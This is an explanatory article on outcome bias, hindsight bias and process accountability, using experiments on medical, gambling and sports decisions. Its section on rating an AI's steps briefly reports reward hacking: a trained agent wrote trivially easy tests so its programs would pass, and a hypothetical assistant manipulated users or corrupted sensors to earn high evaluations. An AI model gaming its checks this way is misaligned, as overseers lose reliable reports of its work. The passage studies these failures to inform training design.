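# Outcome bias, hindsight bias and process accountability in human evaluation of decisions

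## Decisions, outcomes and the rating of single steps

Courts, company boards and voters often have to judge other people's decisions, usually after learning the outcome. Psychologists have described two errors that can result. Outcome bias is rating a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what the judge knows about how the decision maker chose. Hindsight bias is judging an outcome to have been more probable, or easier to foresee, after learning that it happened. Organisational researchers study whether people decide better when they expect to answer for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for its results (outcome accountability).

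Developers of artificial intelligence face a related choice between training a system on the results of its work and training it on people's ratings of its individual steps. People often rate a step before any result exists, and they may judge the step itself or the result they expect from it. Most of the relevant research concerns people judging other people.

### Decision quality and outcome

Decision quality means how good a choice was, given what the decision maker knew or could have found out when choosing. The outcome is what happened afterwards, which depends partly on chance. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), which introduced the standard experimental test of outcome bias, illustrates the difference with simple gambles. In one, a man can choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. If he values money roughly in proportion to the amount, he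 should gamble, because the gamble is worth 0.8 × $300 = $240 on average. One time in five he will win nothing, but his choice will have been just as good as if he had won.

If the chance of winning falls to 20%, the gamble is worth $60 on average, and choosing it over a sure $200 is a bad decision, even though it still pays $300 one time in five.

| | He wins $300 | He wins nothing |
|---|---|---|
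| Good decision: an 80% chance of $300 over a sure $200 | 80% of the time | 20% of the time (bad luck) |
| Bad decision: a 20% chance of $300 over a sure $200 | 20% of the time (dumb luck) | 80% of the time |

Investors use a table like this to review their trades. Schroders' *Distinguishing between skill and luck in investment* credits the behavioural scientists J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker with first promoting it. The blog Farnam Street calls the lower-left cell perhaps the worst of the four, because people who succeed after a bad decision convince themselves that they deserved it and keep deciding the same way.

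The definition also covers what the decision maker could have found out. If the man could have learned the odds with a free phone call and did not bother, that counts against his decision. Baron and Hershey note that after a bad outcome people readily point out that the decision maker might have looked for more options or information. The criticism is equally valid after a good outcome, but fewer people think of making it.

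Baron and Hershey open their paper with three earlier statements of the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome. The French theologian Antoine Arnauld complained in 1662 that people censure an agent for harm that came about by chance, even when the agent acted as wisely as circumstances allowed. People wish to be lucky as much as they wish to be wise, he wrote, yet they "fail to discriminate between fortune and wisdom". He also remarked on how ingenious people are at finding a defect of character to explain somebody's misfortune. In 1974 Brown, Kahr and Peterson warned managers that results are not an infallible way to grade decision makers. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that every real decision is a bet, and that its merit depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Edwards called this a very familiar elementary point. It was familiar to decision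 analysts, and Baron and Hershey wanted to know how well people outside that profession follow it.

### What the actor knew and what the judge knows

Their argument for ignoring the outcome is short. Nobody can give a decision maker advice that rests on what will only become known later, so later information has no direct place in judging the advice or the choice. An outcome taken by itself could improve a decision only if the decision maker were clairvoyant. In ordinary life, though, a judge rarely knows everything that the decision maker knew, and an outcome can hint at what is missing. Baron and Hershey therefore sort information about the possible outcomes and their probabilities by who holds it:

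- Actor information is what only the decision maker knew, at the time of the decision.
- Judge information is what only the evaluator knows, at the time of the evaluation.
- Joint information is what both of them know.

Baron and Hershey discuss an earlier study of nurses that illustrates three kinds of information. A nurse leaves a patient's bed rail down, and the patient falls out of bed. Nurse and supervisor both know that the rail was down, so this is joint information. The fall is judge information, because the nurse could not know of it when leaving the rail down. Whether the patient seemed alert that evening is actor information, since perhaps only the nurse saw it. A fall makes it somewhat more likely that the patient was drowsy, so a supervisor who thinks worse of the nurse for that reason may be drawing a sound inference.

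Suppose instead that the supervisor was in the room and saw everything the nurse saw. The supervisor then learns nothing more about the decision from the fall, so marking the nurse down for it is outcome bias. Baron and Hershey created this situation in their experiments by telling participants everything relevant that the decision maker knew, and participants still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. The judge can also be the person who made the decision, looking back on it later.

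### Rating the steps of an AI system's work

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Given a school mathematics problem or a software fault, it can write out its work as a series of steps. Developers improve such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. Outcome supervision bases the reward on the final result, such as whether the answer is right or the program runs, while process supervision rates each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school mathematics and noted that the distinction applies to any sequence of actions.

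A step rater is a person or model that scores one intermediate step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the steps of machine-written solutions to hard mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. They used about 800,000 of these labels to train a reward model, which learns to predict the ratings and can then supply them in bulk. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe ratings from human annotators, automatic checks and mixtures of the two, for work that now includes computer code and website navigation. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small model to label steps, although the model's reward depends only on whether it judges the final outcome correctly.

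A score on a step can mean different things. Uesato and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model that score every step. One estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct, and the other estimates the probability that the steps so far are correct. In arithmetic the two mostly agree, because a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues expect them to diverge more in other fields, where undesirable behaviour can help produce a highly rated result.

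The main reason for rewarding steps is that rewarding only the result also rewards whatever means produced it, including means that nobody sees. One of the models that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included the statement that there are two days in a day. That error is harmless, but they also describe a hypothetical assistant that learns to maximise users' reported satisfaction by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. *The spectrum* (2022), an early statement of the case for rewarding steps by the research organisation Ought, argues that much more capable systems will eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that is the easier way to a high evaluation. Rating the action itself gives no credit for the action's later effects on the evaluation. The essay also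 gives a practical reason to reward steps, which is that for some tasks, such as forecasts over decades, no outcome will be available in time to train on.

Rating single steps does not remove the problem if training still adds the ratings together. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had an agent write tests for a program and then write the program, with a reward at each stage. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum, and the agent learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any program would pass them. Their remedy trains each step on its own reward, to which an overseer may add an estimate of how useful the step will be later, called non-myopic approval. The overseer may put a great deal of work into this estimate, even using a prediction market, but must not use what the step actually led to.

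The essay *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* compares a system trained with process-based supervision to an employee whose boss occasionally picks out a step and judges how good it seems, without carrying it out. Consequences in the world then count only to the extent that the boss anticipates them, so the training depends heavily on how the boss makes those predictions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained in this way will not learn good strategies that its overseers fail to understand, and they do not recommend the method for present systems.

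### One proposal, three raters

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent, a language model set up to read, change and run software over many steps, to find out why some invoices show the wrong total. The agent finds four places in the billing module that round amounts, each by a slightly different rule. It proposes to rewrite the module so that one function does all the rounding, and then to fix the bug. A ten-line patch would probably correct the invoices at once but leave the four rules in place. The rewrite would remove the cause, but it touches some 600 lines, and the existing tests cover only about half of them. The essay *Process orientation* lists "should we refactor this component now or not?" among everyday decisions, and recommends asking of each whether it was right at the time, given the knowledge and abilities of whoever made it.

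Three people score the agent's proposal from 0 to 10 as a next step. The success rater knows that the invoices were correct and the update shipped on time. The failure rater knows that the rewrite broke the tax calculation and the shop had to go back to the old version. The early rater scores the proposal a minute after the agent makes it, before any code has changed.

All three see the same bug report, code and proposal, which make up their joint information with the agent. Suppose they also see everything else the agent had, so that no actor information is left. This is a generous assumption for a real system, since the reasoning a model writes down need not match the computation that produced its answer, as Uesato and colleagues caution. The success rater and the failure rater differ only in their judge information, and by the definition of decision quality that difference should not affect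 the score. If the success rater gives 8 and the failure rater gives 4, at least one of them is wrong. The failure rater may also feel that anybody could have foreseen the trouble with the tax calculation, which would be hindsight bias in addition to outcome bias.

Some raters in AI training know something about the outcome when they judge a step. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer to each problem, so a labeller could often see that a solution was bound to go wrong. Process supervision of long projects and non-myopic approval, however, both require raters who judge a step before its outcome is known.

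The early rater doesn't know the outcome, so it can't bias her, but she still has to think about the future because she could hardly judge the proposal without considering the stakes and the odds of a rewrite. She can work through the proposal itself, asking what the four rounding rules have to do with the bug and weighing the untested half of the module against the benefit. She can also form an impression of whether this project will end well with this agent, and give a score that reflects it. Uesato and colleagues allow for both when they note that a person evaluating intermediate steps may be judging the reasoning or deferring to evaluations of the outcomes that follow from it. The predicted outcome is the result a rater expects, deliberately or not, when the real one is unknown. It is an open question how far the predicted outcome replaces the known outcome in the early rater's score,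 and whether it then pulls the score away from the quality of the proposal as a known success or failure would.

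## Outcome bias: rating the same decision differently after success and failure

Baron and Hershey put real people in much the same position as the two invented raters in the invoice example. In five experiments, they described a decision, stated the odds the decision maker faced, reported the result and asked for a rating. They counted any gap between ratings after success and ratings after failure as outcome bias. Other researchers have since looked for the same pattern among doctors, sports coaches and the boards of football clubs.

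### Operations that succeed and operations that fail

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 to −3. A 3 meant "clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable", a 0 meant the decision and its opposite were equally good, and a −3 meant "incorrect and inexcusable". Baron and Hershey reminded the students that they were rating the thinking behind each decision.

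In one case, a 55-year-old man had to give up work he enjoyed because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. (Baron and Hershey chose 8% after pilot tests, so that the decision would look difficult.) His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version, and the man died in another. Students were told the 8% risk in both versions, and each student rated both, with other cases in between. The mean rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

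The 20 students each rated seven such pairs, and on average they rated the successful version 0.70 points higher than the failed one. Across the 140 comparisons, they rated the successful version higher in 44.3%, the failed version higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in 46.4%.

The gap varied a good deal between cases. It was largest for a doctor's choice between two diagnostic tests that were equally good on the figures given. Students rated the choice −0.07 when the operation that followed the test succeeded and −1.30 when it failed. They gave a doctor who ordered a worthless test before treating a foot infection almost the same rating whether the infection cleared up (1.15) or not (1.20).

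Perhaps the students suspected that physicians knew more than the description revealed, in which case a bad result could be fair evidence against the physicians. To check this, Baron and Hershey included versions in which the patient makes the decision. The gap was smaller for patients (0.48) than for physicians (0.80), but it did not disappear.

The second experiment used 41 students and a finer scale, from −30 to 30. The mean gap was 4.97 points when a physician chose surgery, 4.15 when the patient chose it, and 3.50 for decisions about a diagnostic test. In the test cases, a woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her doctor agree to treat it at once only if the chance is 20% or more. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm for 20% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women like her, 40 would have cancer and a positive X-ray, and 190 would have a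 positive X-ray without cancer. A positive result would raise her chance of cancer to only 40 in 230, or about 17%. This is below the 20% threshold, so the X-ray cannot change the treatment, and a doctor who skips it has decided well.

The students instead favored the doctor who ordered the useless X-ray, rating that decision 16.8 when the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 when she turned out to have cancer. They rated the decision to skip the X-ray −1.0 and −9.3, respectively. Knowing the outcome changed the ratings of both doctors, but the students' misreading of the test changed them more, so outcome bias was not the largest source of error in this example.

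### Gambles and decks of cards

Real medical decisions are rarely this clear-cut, and Baron and Hershey worried that students would find the cases implausible, so they used money in the third experiment. Forty students rated choices between simple gambles, knowing that a fair roulette wheel settled every result and that nobody had any further information. Using gambles also let the researchers report what would have happened if the person had chosen differently, which usually can't be known in medicine.

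One of the choices, described earlier, was between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. The students rated it as follows, again on a scale from −30 to 30.

| The man's choice | What the wheel brought | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He wins $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He wins nothing | −6.5 |
| The sure $200 | The gamble would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| The sure $200 | The gamble would have won nothing | 15.1 |

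Students rated a man's decision to take a sure $200 lower when they learned that he had missed out on $300, even though he received $200 either way. Across all the gambles in the experiment, the result people received changed ratings by 9.91 points, and the result of the option they turned down changed them by 5.03.

So far every student had seen the same decision with both results, and Baron and Hershey worried that this might suggest that the result mattered. In the fifth experiment, each person therefore saw only one result. The participants were 111 students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making. They imagined another student choosing gambles on behalf of both of them, with $20 each at stake every time. They then said whether they would let that student make two more choices, at prices ranging from being paid $5 to paying $5.

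The student in the story chooses one of two decks to draw from on each turn and wins by drawing a red card. One deck is ordinary, with half its cards red, and the other is a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards. The student tries each deck once and either wins both times or loses both times. When the mystery deck comes first, the student who loses makes a better second choice than the one who wins, even though both switch to the ordinary deck. A red card from the mystery deck is some evidence that it holds many red cards, which is a reason to stay with it, while a black card is a reason to leave it.

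Participants still trusted the winner more. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student decide and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. The others did not change their answers. The pattern was similar when the ordinary deck came first, though more people left their answers unchanged. This is the most informative of the five experiments, because a participant who judged only the choices should have leaned the other way.

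### People who say that the outcome should not count

People also use "bad decision" to mean a decision that ended badly, so participants may have been rating how the decision turned out. To test this, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether one ought to take the outcome into account when evaluating a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still rated successes above failures. Four of the eight believed that they had ignored the outcomes, yet they rated successes higher by 0.43, 0.29, 1.43 and 0.71 points.

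Eight people is a tiny sample, so every participant in the fourth experiment was asked the question. The experiment also ruled out more explanations that don't involve bias. Participants read that the physician who made the decision never performed the procedure, had no control over who did, and knew nothing relevant that the participant did not. They rated each decision and predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if patients would use the prediction to choose a doctor.

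Baron and Hershey used a person's ratings of decisions only if that person said outcomes should not affect them. The 29 people who remained still rated decisions 2.90 points higher after good results than after bad ones, on a scale from −30 to 30. The same rule left 25 people's predictions of competence, which were 3.41 points higher after good results. Many of these people admitted at the end that the outcomes had influenced them, and most of those said they had not thought about the matter until the final questions.

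### Why outcomes move ratings

Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people overextend a useful rule of thumb, which is to judge decisions by their results. The rule is sensible when you know little about how somebody reached a decision, because the result is often the best evidence you have. People may then keep using it even when they know everything that the decision maker knew. They may also have learned it as a rigid rule by watching others take the blame when reasonable decisions went wrong. Some participants in the fourth experiment wrote that the outcome indicates how well somebody decided.

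An outcome may also change which arguments come to mind. When a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death stands out as a reason against operating, even when the judge tries to think the case through afresh. Baron and Hershey tested this by having participants rate the importance of arguments for and against each choice. After good results, participants gave more weight to the arguments in favour of a physician's decision to operate. They did not do this for patients' decisions or in the X-ray cases. In the gambles, the effect appeared for results people had received but not for results they had missed. Baron and Hershey could not explain the discrepancy and concluded that attention accounts for at most part of the bias.

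Another possibility is that people treat luck as a personal trait. Baron and Hershey did not test this directly, but some people who defended using outcomes came close to saying it. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". This belief gives people a bad reason to prefer a lucky doctor.

Finally, participants may have doubted what the experimenters told them the decision maker knew, and assumed that a doctor whose patient died had missed some warning. Baron and Hershey count this as bias too, provided the judge has no good reason for the doubt. They tried to rule out hindsight bias, another way the outcome could affect ratings, by stating the probabilities in advance.

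### A larger replication

Twenty students is a small sample for an effect cited over a thousand times. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of the first experiment with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They used only the bypass case, and each participant saw one version, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed.

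The scale was the same as in 1988, so the mean ratings can stand side by side.

| Who decides | Result of the operation | Baron and Hershey: each person rates all versions | Aiyer and colleagues: each person rates one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Success | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| Physician | Failure | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Success | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Patient | Failure | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The gap for physicians grew from 0.90 to 1.36 points and the gap for patients from 0.25 to 0.86. In the replication, Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, was 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Participants rated the physician's and the patient's decisions alike when the operation succeeded, but judged the physician's more harshly when it failed.

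Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether people should consider the outcome when evaluating a decision, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Their participants differed sharply from the students in the 1988 study. The average answer was 4.44 among those who read about a success and 4.20 among those who read about a failure, so most people thought the outcome should count. Yet when asked to explain their ratings, only 116 of 705 people gave the outcome as their reason.

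Much of the replication's large effect comes from people who were applying a standard they endorse, and calling that a bias assumes that Baron and Hershey are right about what decision quality is. The 44 participants who said the outcome should probably or definitely not count are the better test. They rated the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure (d = 0.64). With so few people the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.21 to 1.08), but it agrees with what Baron and Hershey found.

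In the replication, Aiyer and colleagues also explored possible mechanisms. People who read about a success were more inclined to think that most others would have chosen the operation too, and this belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias. Neither the perceived importance of outcomes nor the responsibility people assigned to the decision maker explained any measurable part of it. The researchers advise caution about these analyses, which they had not preregistered. Participants answered the questions after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying a score they had already given.

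Neither study included a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so their results cannot show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

### Doctors and coaches

Students and online volunteers have no practice in judging surgeons, but outcome bias has also been studied in experts. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had caused harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only the severity of the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. The reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

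In 15 of the 21 pairs, the reviewers were significantly less likely to approve of the care when the injury was severe. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. These are large shifts for people judging work in their own specialty. Some of the effect might be reasonable inference, since a case summary always leaves things out and a severe injury may be evidence of what is missing. But apart from the injury, both versions of each case gave the same facts, and the ratings could affect a colleague's reputation.

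Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot assign different outcomes to the same decision, so they look for outcomes decided by chance. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) uses narrow wins and losses in professional basketball, because whether a team wins or loses by one point depends mostly on luck. Price writes in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that the three economists checked this and found that teams that win by one point and teams that lose by one point have almost the same record over the five games before and the five games after.

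A coach who judged his strategy sensibly would treat a close loss and a close win alike. In data from over 20,000 NBA basketball games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. They did so even when they had expected to lose.

The economists also looked at free throws, the unguarded shots that a player takes after a foul. A coach has practically no influence on how many of these the other team makes, yet when opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters in the next game. Price rejects the explanation that some coaches are skilled at having their players foul poor shooters, because those coaches' opponents would then shoot consistently badly from game to game, and they don't. Betting markets also cannot predict which team will be luckier at free throws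 on a given night.

Half a percentage point is small, but the 17% gap is more substantial. BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again* reports that, according to the economists' model, the hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season. In an earlier version of the paper, Lefgren and colleagues found that professional American football coaches revised their attacking strategy after a loss even when the defence had been at fault.

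Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same jump at the line between winning and losing in the NBA, women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League. They call the bias credible and robust but say it has weakened over time.

A change of line-up is only indirect evidence of what a coach thinks of his earlier choice, because he might want to shake up a disappointed team or show the owners that he is doing something. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, looked at ratings more directly by comparing the marks coaches gave individual professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches marked players sharply lower after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled. The bias was stronger where objective measures were less complete and coaches had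 to fill the gaps with their own judgment. This fits the rule-of-thumb explanation well, since people with less direct evidence about a performance have more reason to rely on the result.

### Rewarding and punishing luck

Economists have also asked whether people reward or punish others for luck. *Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) reviews several experiments. Brownback and Kuhn (2019) found that people punished others for bad luck even when they could observe exactly how much of the result came from effort and how much from luck. König-Kersting and colleagues (2021) found that people rewarded good results from investments with known odds, even when they had disagreed with the investment strategy beforehand. Gauriot and Page (2019) studied shots in European football that hit the goalpost, where it is close to random whether the ball goes in. Players whose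 shots went in got more playing time in the next match.

Jedelhauser and colleagues studied 149 dismissals in the five leading European leagues between 2016 and 2021 to find out whether clubs dismiss coaches for bad luck. They measured a team's luck by how many important opposing players had missed its matches through injury, compared with the league median. Coaches do not control these injuries but benefit from them, and the researchers confirmed that teams with more of this luck stood higher in the table.

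Clubs dismissed their coach after about one match in a hundred. An increase of one standard deviation in luck lowered that chance by 28%. Almost all of the effect came from bad luck, and good luck gave coaches no measurable protection. Jedelhauser and colleagues report that one standard deviation of bad luck raised the chance of dismissal by about 52%, but their published coefficient and standard deviation imply about 36%. Either way, bad luck made dismissal more likely. Its effect was larger when the team stood lower in the table than it had finished the season before. Jedelhauser and colleagues suggest that pressure distracts boards from the relevant information.

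*For What It's Worth* (van Ours, 2025) separated luck from performance in another way. It examined 264 manager replacements in the same five leagues between 2017 and 2025. It measured how well a team had played by its expected goals, which estimate the chance that an average player would score from each shot, given the distance, angle and type of attack. It then compared the points a team had won in its last three matches with the points its play had deserved. Recent points predicted replacement in all five leagues, but deserved points did so only in Germany.

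Clubs that replaced their manager after a poor run then earned 0.24 to 0.42 more points per match, which could persuade a board that it had made a good decision. Van Ours thinks the replacement did not cause the improvement, because unusually bad runs tend to end by themselves. These clubs were as far behind bookmakers' expectations at the end of the season as on the day they replaced the manager.

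van Ours published the study in the *Journal of Economic Psychology* in 2026. He offers a reason for hesitating over the word "bias". A board has to answer to stakeholders who may not care about expected goals, so sacking an unlucky manager may be in its interest even if it knows that he was unlucky. The football studies show clearly that luck affects what happens to people. They are weaker evidence that the people in charge misjudge a manager's decisions.

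The field studies also differ on whether good luck helps as much as bad luck hurts. Goalscorers benefited from a lucky bounce, while coaches suffered for bad luck but did not benefit from good luck.

### What reduces the effect

Showing people the same decision with both results seems to reduce outcome bias but not eliminate it. Baron and Hershey expected this because participants who remember their earlier rating can repeat it, and many of their students said they had done so. This probably explains why almost half of the pairs in the first experiment received equal ratings. The gaps were larger in the replication, where each participant saw only one result, which also suggests that seeing both results reduces the bias.

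The comparison is confounded, however, because Aiyer and colleagues recruited a different kind of participant and used a single case. They also required participants to state correctly whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision, which may have focused their attention on the result. In ordinary life, people rarely see both results of the same decision, since a patient either survives or does not.

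Clear instructions did not eliminate outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's experiments. They asked participants to rate the thinking behind the decision, and in the fourth experiment they spelled out that the physician had no further information and no part in the operation. Participants who understood all this and agreed that the outcome was irrelevant still gave higher ratings after successes. None of the five experiments compared a group explicitly told to ignore the outcome with a group that was not, so they cannot show how much such an instruction would help. The experiments do show, as Baron and Hershey conclude, that agreeing with the principle is not enough to prevent the bias.

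Giving people something specific to think about may work better. Aiyer and colleagues cite experiments by Sezer and colleagues (2016) in which drawing raters' attention to a decision maker's intentions before they gave a rating reduced outcome bias. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest reviewing a decision that turned out badly from the decision maker's point of view at the time. Ferguson's finding implies that fuller records of the performance would also help, because raters would have fewer gaps to fill.

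The most reliable remedy is to hide the outcome from reviewers. PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, advises hospitals not to reveal a patient's outcome to the people who classify possible diagnostic errors. It recommends that an independent panel assess how staff provided the care, using a structured, evidence-based method. The anaesthesiologists in Caplan and colleagues' study could not have judged care more harshly because of a permanent injury if they had not known about it. Hiding the outcome works only if the rest of the case file does not reveal it, and reviewers who know the patient or the hospital may already have heard the result.

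## Hindsight bias: overestimating how predictable a known outcome was

Baron and Hershey told their participants the odds each decision maker faced. Outside the laboratory, an evaluator usually has to estimate the odds, often after learning what happened, which leaves room for hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers on the bias in their review, *Hindsight Bias*.

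A malpractice case illustrates hindsight bias. A physician sees nothing wrong in a patient's X-ray, but a later X-ray shows a tumour. A second physician, who has seen the later image, testifies that the first should have spotted the tumour in the earlier image. The later X-ray is a sound basis for treating the patient now, but a poor one for deciding what the first physician could have seen.

### A war with four possible endings

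Baruch Fischhoff ran the first experiments on hindsight bias for his doctorate at the Hebrew University and published them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975; reprinted in 2003). Students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One described the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and knew the mountains. The British commanders were used to fighting in the plains, and their troops suffered from the heat and the cold.

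Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups of 20. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a final sentence that reported a different one of four possible endings as true. The British actually won, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated the probability of each ending in light of the passage, with the four estimates totalling 100%.

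| Ending | Mean probability from students told no ending | Mean probability from students told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a passage about a near-riot in Atlanta and two about patients in psychotherapy, and he gave some passages to more than one set of students. This produced 24 comparisons like those in the table. In every one, students gave an ending a higher average probability if they had read that it happened. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Reporting an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the less likely the ending had seemed, the more those odds grew. Only 2.1% of students told of an ending gave it a probability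 of 100%.

The students also rated how relevant each statement in the passage was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. In a class of Hebrew-speaking students, the statement that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 among those told no ending, 5.78 among those told that the British won, and 4.11 among those told that the Gurkhas won. The statement that the British had trouble even finding the enemy seems to favour the Gurkhas, but it also scored highest among students told that the British won.

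Hindsight bias is a problem for anyone who reviews a failed decision by looking for warning signs that the decision maker missed. Roese and Vohs give the example of a manager who hires someone with good credentials. The new employee does poorly, and senior management then finds several signs that the manager supposedly should have noticed. Knowing how the hire turned out affects which facts in the file look like warning signs.

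### Answering as somebody who did not know

Some of the increase in the first experiment could be legitimate learning. A person who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare, and may be right to think a Gurkha victory more likely than before. Fischhoff acknowledged this and addressed it in his second experiment. He gave 80 new students the passages with endings and asked them to answer "as you would have had you not known what happened". Anything they learned from an ending should not have affected these answers.

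Reporting an ending still raised its estimated probability by 9.2 percentage points on average, which was not significantly less than the 10.8 in the first experiment. The estimate was higher in 13 of 16 comparisons, and the students' relevance ratings again depended on the ending they had read. Fischhoff concluded that people either do not notice how an outcome changes their view or cannot undo the change.

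The effect was much weaker for the Gurkha passage in this experiment. Students told that the British had won gave that outcome a probability of 29.8%, against 29.4% from students not told the outcome. For two of the other three endings, students told that the ending had occurred rated it slightly less likely than students not told the outcome did. Most of the average effect therefore came from the other three passages. Fischhoff attributed the weak Gurkha results to sampling error, which is plausible with 15 to 20 students in a group.

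In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending overestimated how likely it had seemed to the others by an average of 8.7 points. An evaluator who asks what a decision maker should have expected has much the same task.

### Replications and average size

The open-science group FORRT lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study in its online atlas of replications. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021), closely repeated the second experiment, in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants. The average effect was medium-sized by convention (Cohen's d = 0.60).

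Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preprint also called *Hindsight Bias*, preregistered a replication of the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. The interval in their abstract, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided for that estimate and may contain a misprint. The atlas also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024). That study also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its main result in almost the same words, so the two replications may rest on the same data.

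Researchers have studied hindsight bias in many different ways, so a single experiment matters less. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable, which they called a small effect. They estimated that the bias might lead anywhere from none to at most 7–27% of people to make a different decision, depending on how familiar people are with the task and what they learn about the outcome.

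*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect size of d = 0.39, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.42. This is close to the other result, a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a d of about 0.35. With a d of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who do not.

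These averages may overstate the bias among people who evaluate real decisions. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are closer to what an evaluator sees. They also found smaller effects when the outcome was good or bad than when it was neutral.

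### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

In *How many hindsight biases are there?*, Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008) argue that hindsight bias, which researchers originally treated as one thing, is three. People may misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believe that the outcome was inevitable ("it had to happen"), or believe that they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). In studies of political elections, Blank and colleagues found that memory distortion and the sense of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated and sometimes went in opposite directions. Roese and Vohs accept the division and propose different causes for each form, but they describe the evidence for separating the forms as sparse.

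Memory distortion can only affect people who made a forecast. To study it, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not.

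The proposed explanation is that people who cannot remember an old estimate rebuild it from what they know now. Learning the outcome also strengthens the memories that fit it, while memories that do not fit stay inactive. Hindsight bias may be a side effect of useful learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes work by Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023), who found that people misremembered their earlier estimates even when they had learned only the true values of other objects of the same kind. They also made better estimates for new objects.

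A known outcome seems inevitable mainly because people look for its causes and form a coherent story that leads to it. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where somebody starting at the entrance could get lost. Surprising outcomes increase the bias only if people can explain them. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people can see that many causes might lead to many futures, but in hindsight they focus on the one outcome that occurred and reduce its causes to a few.

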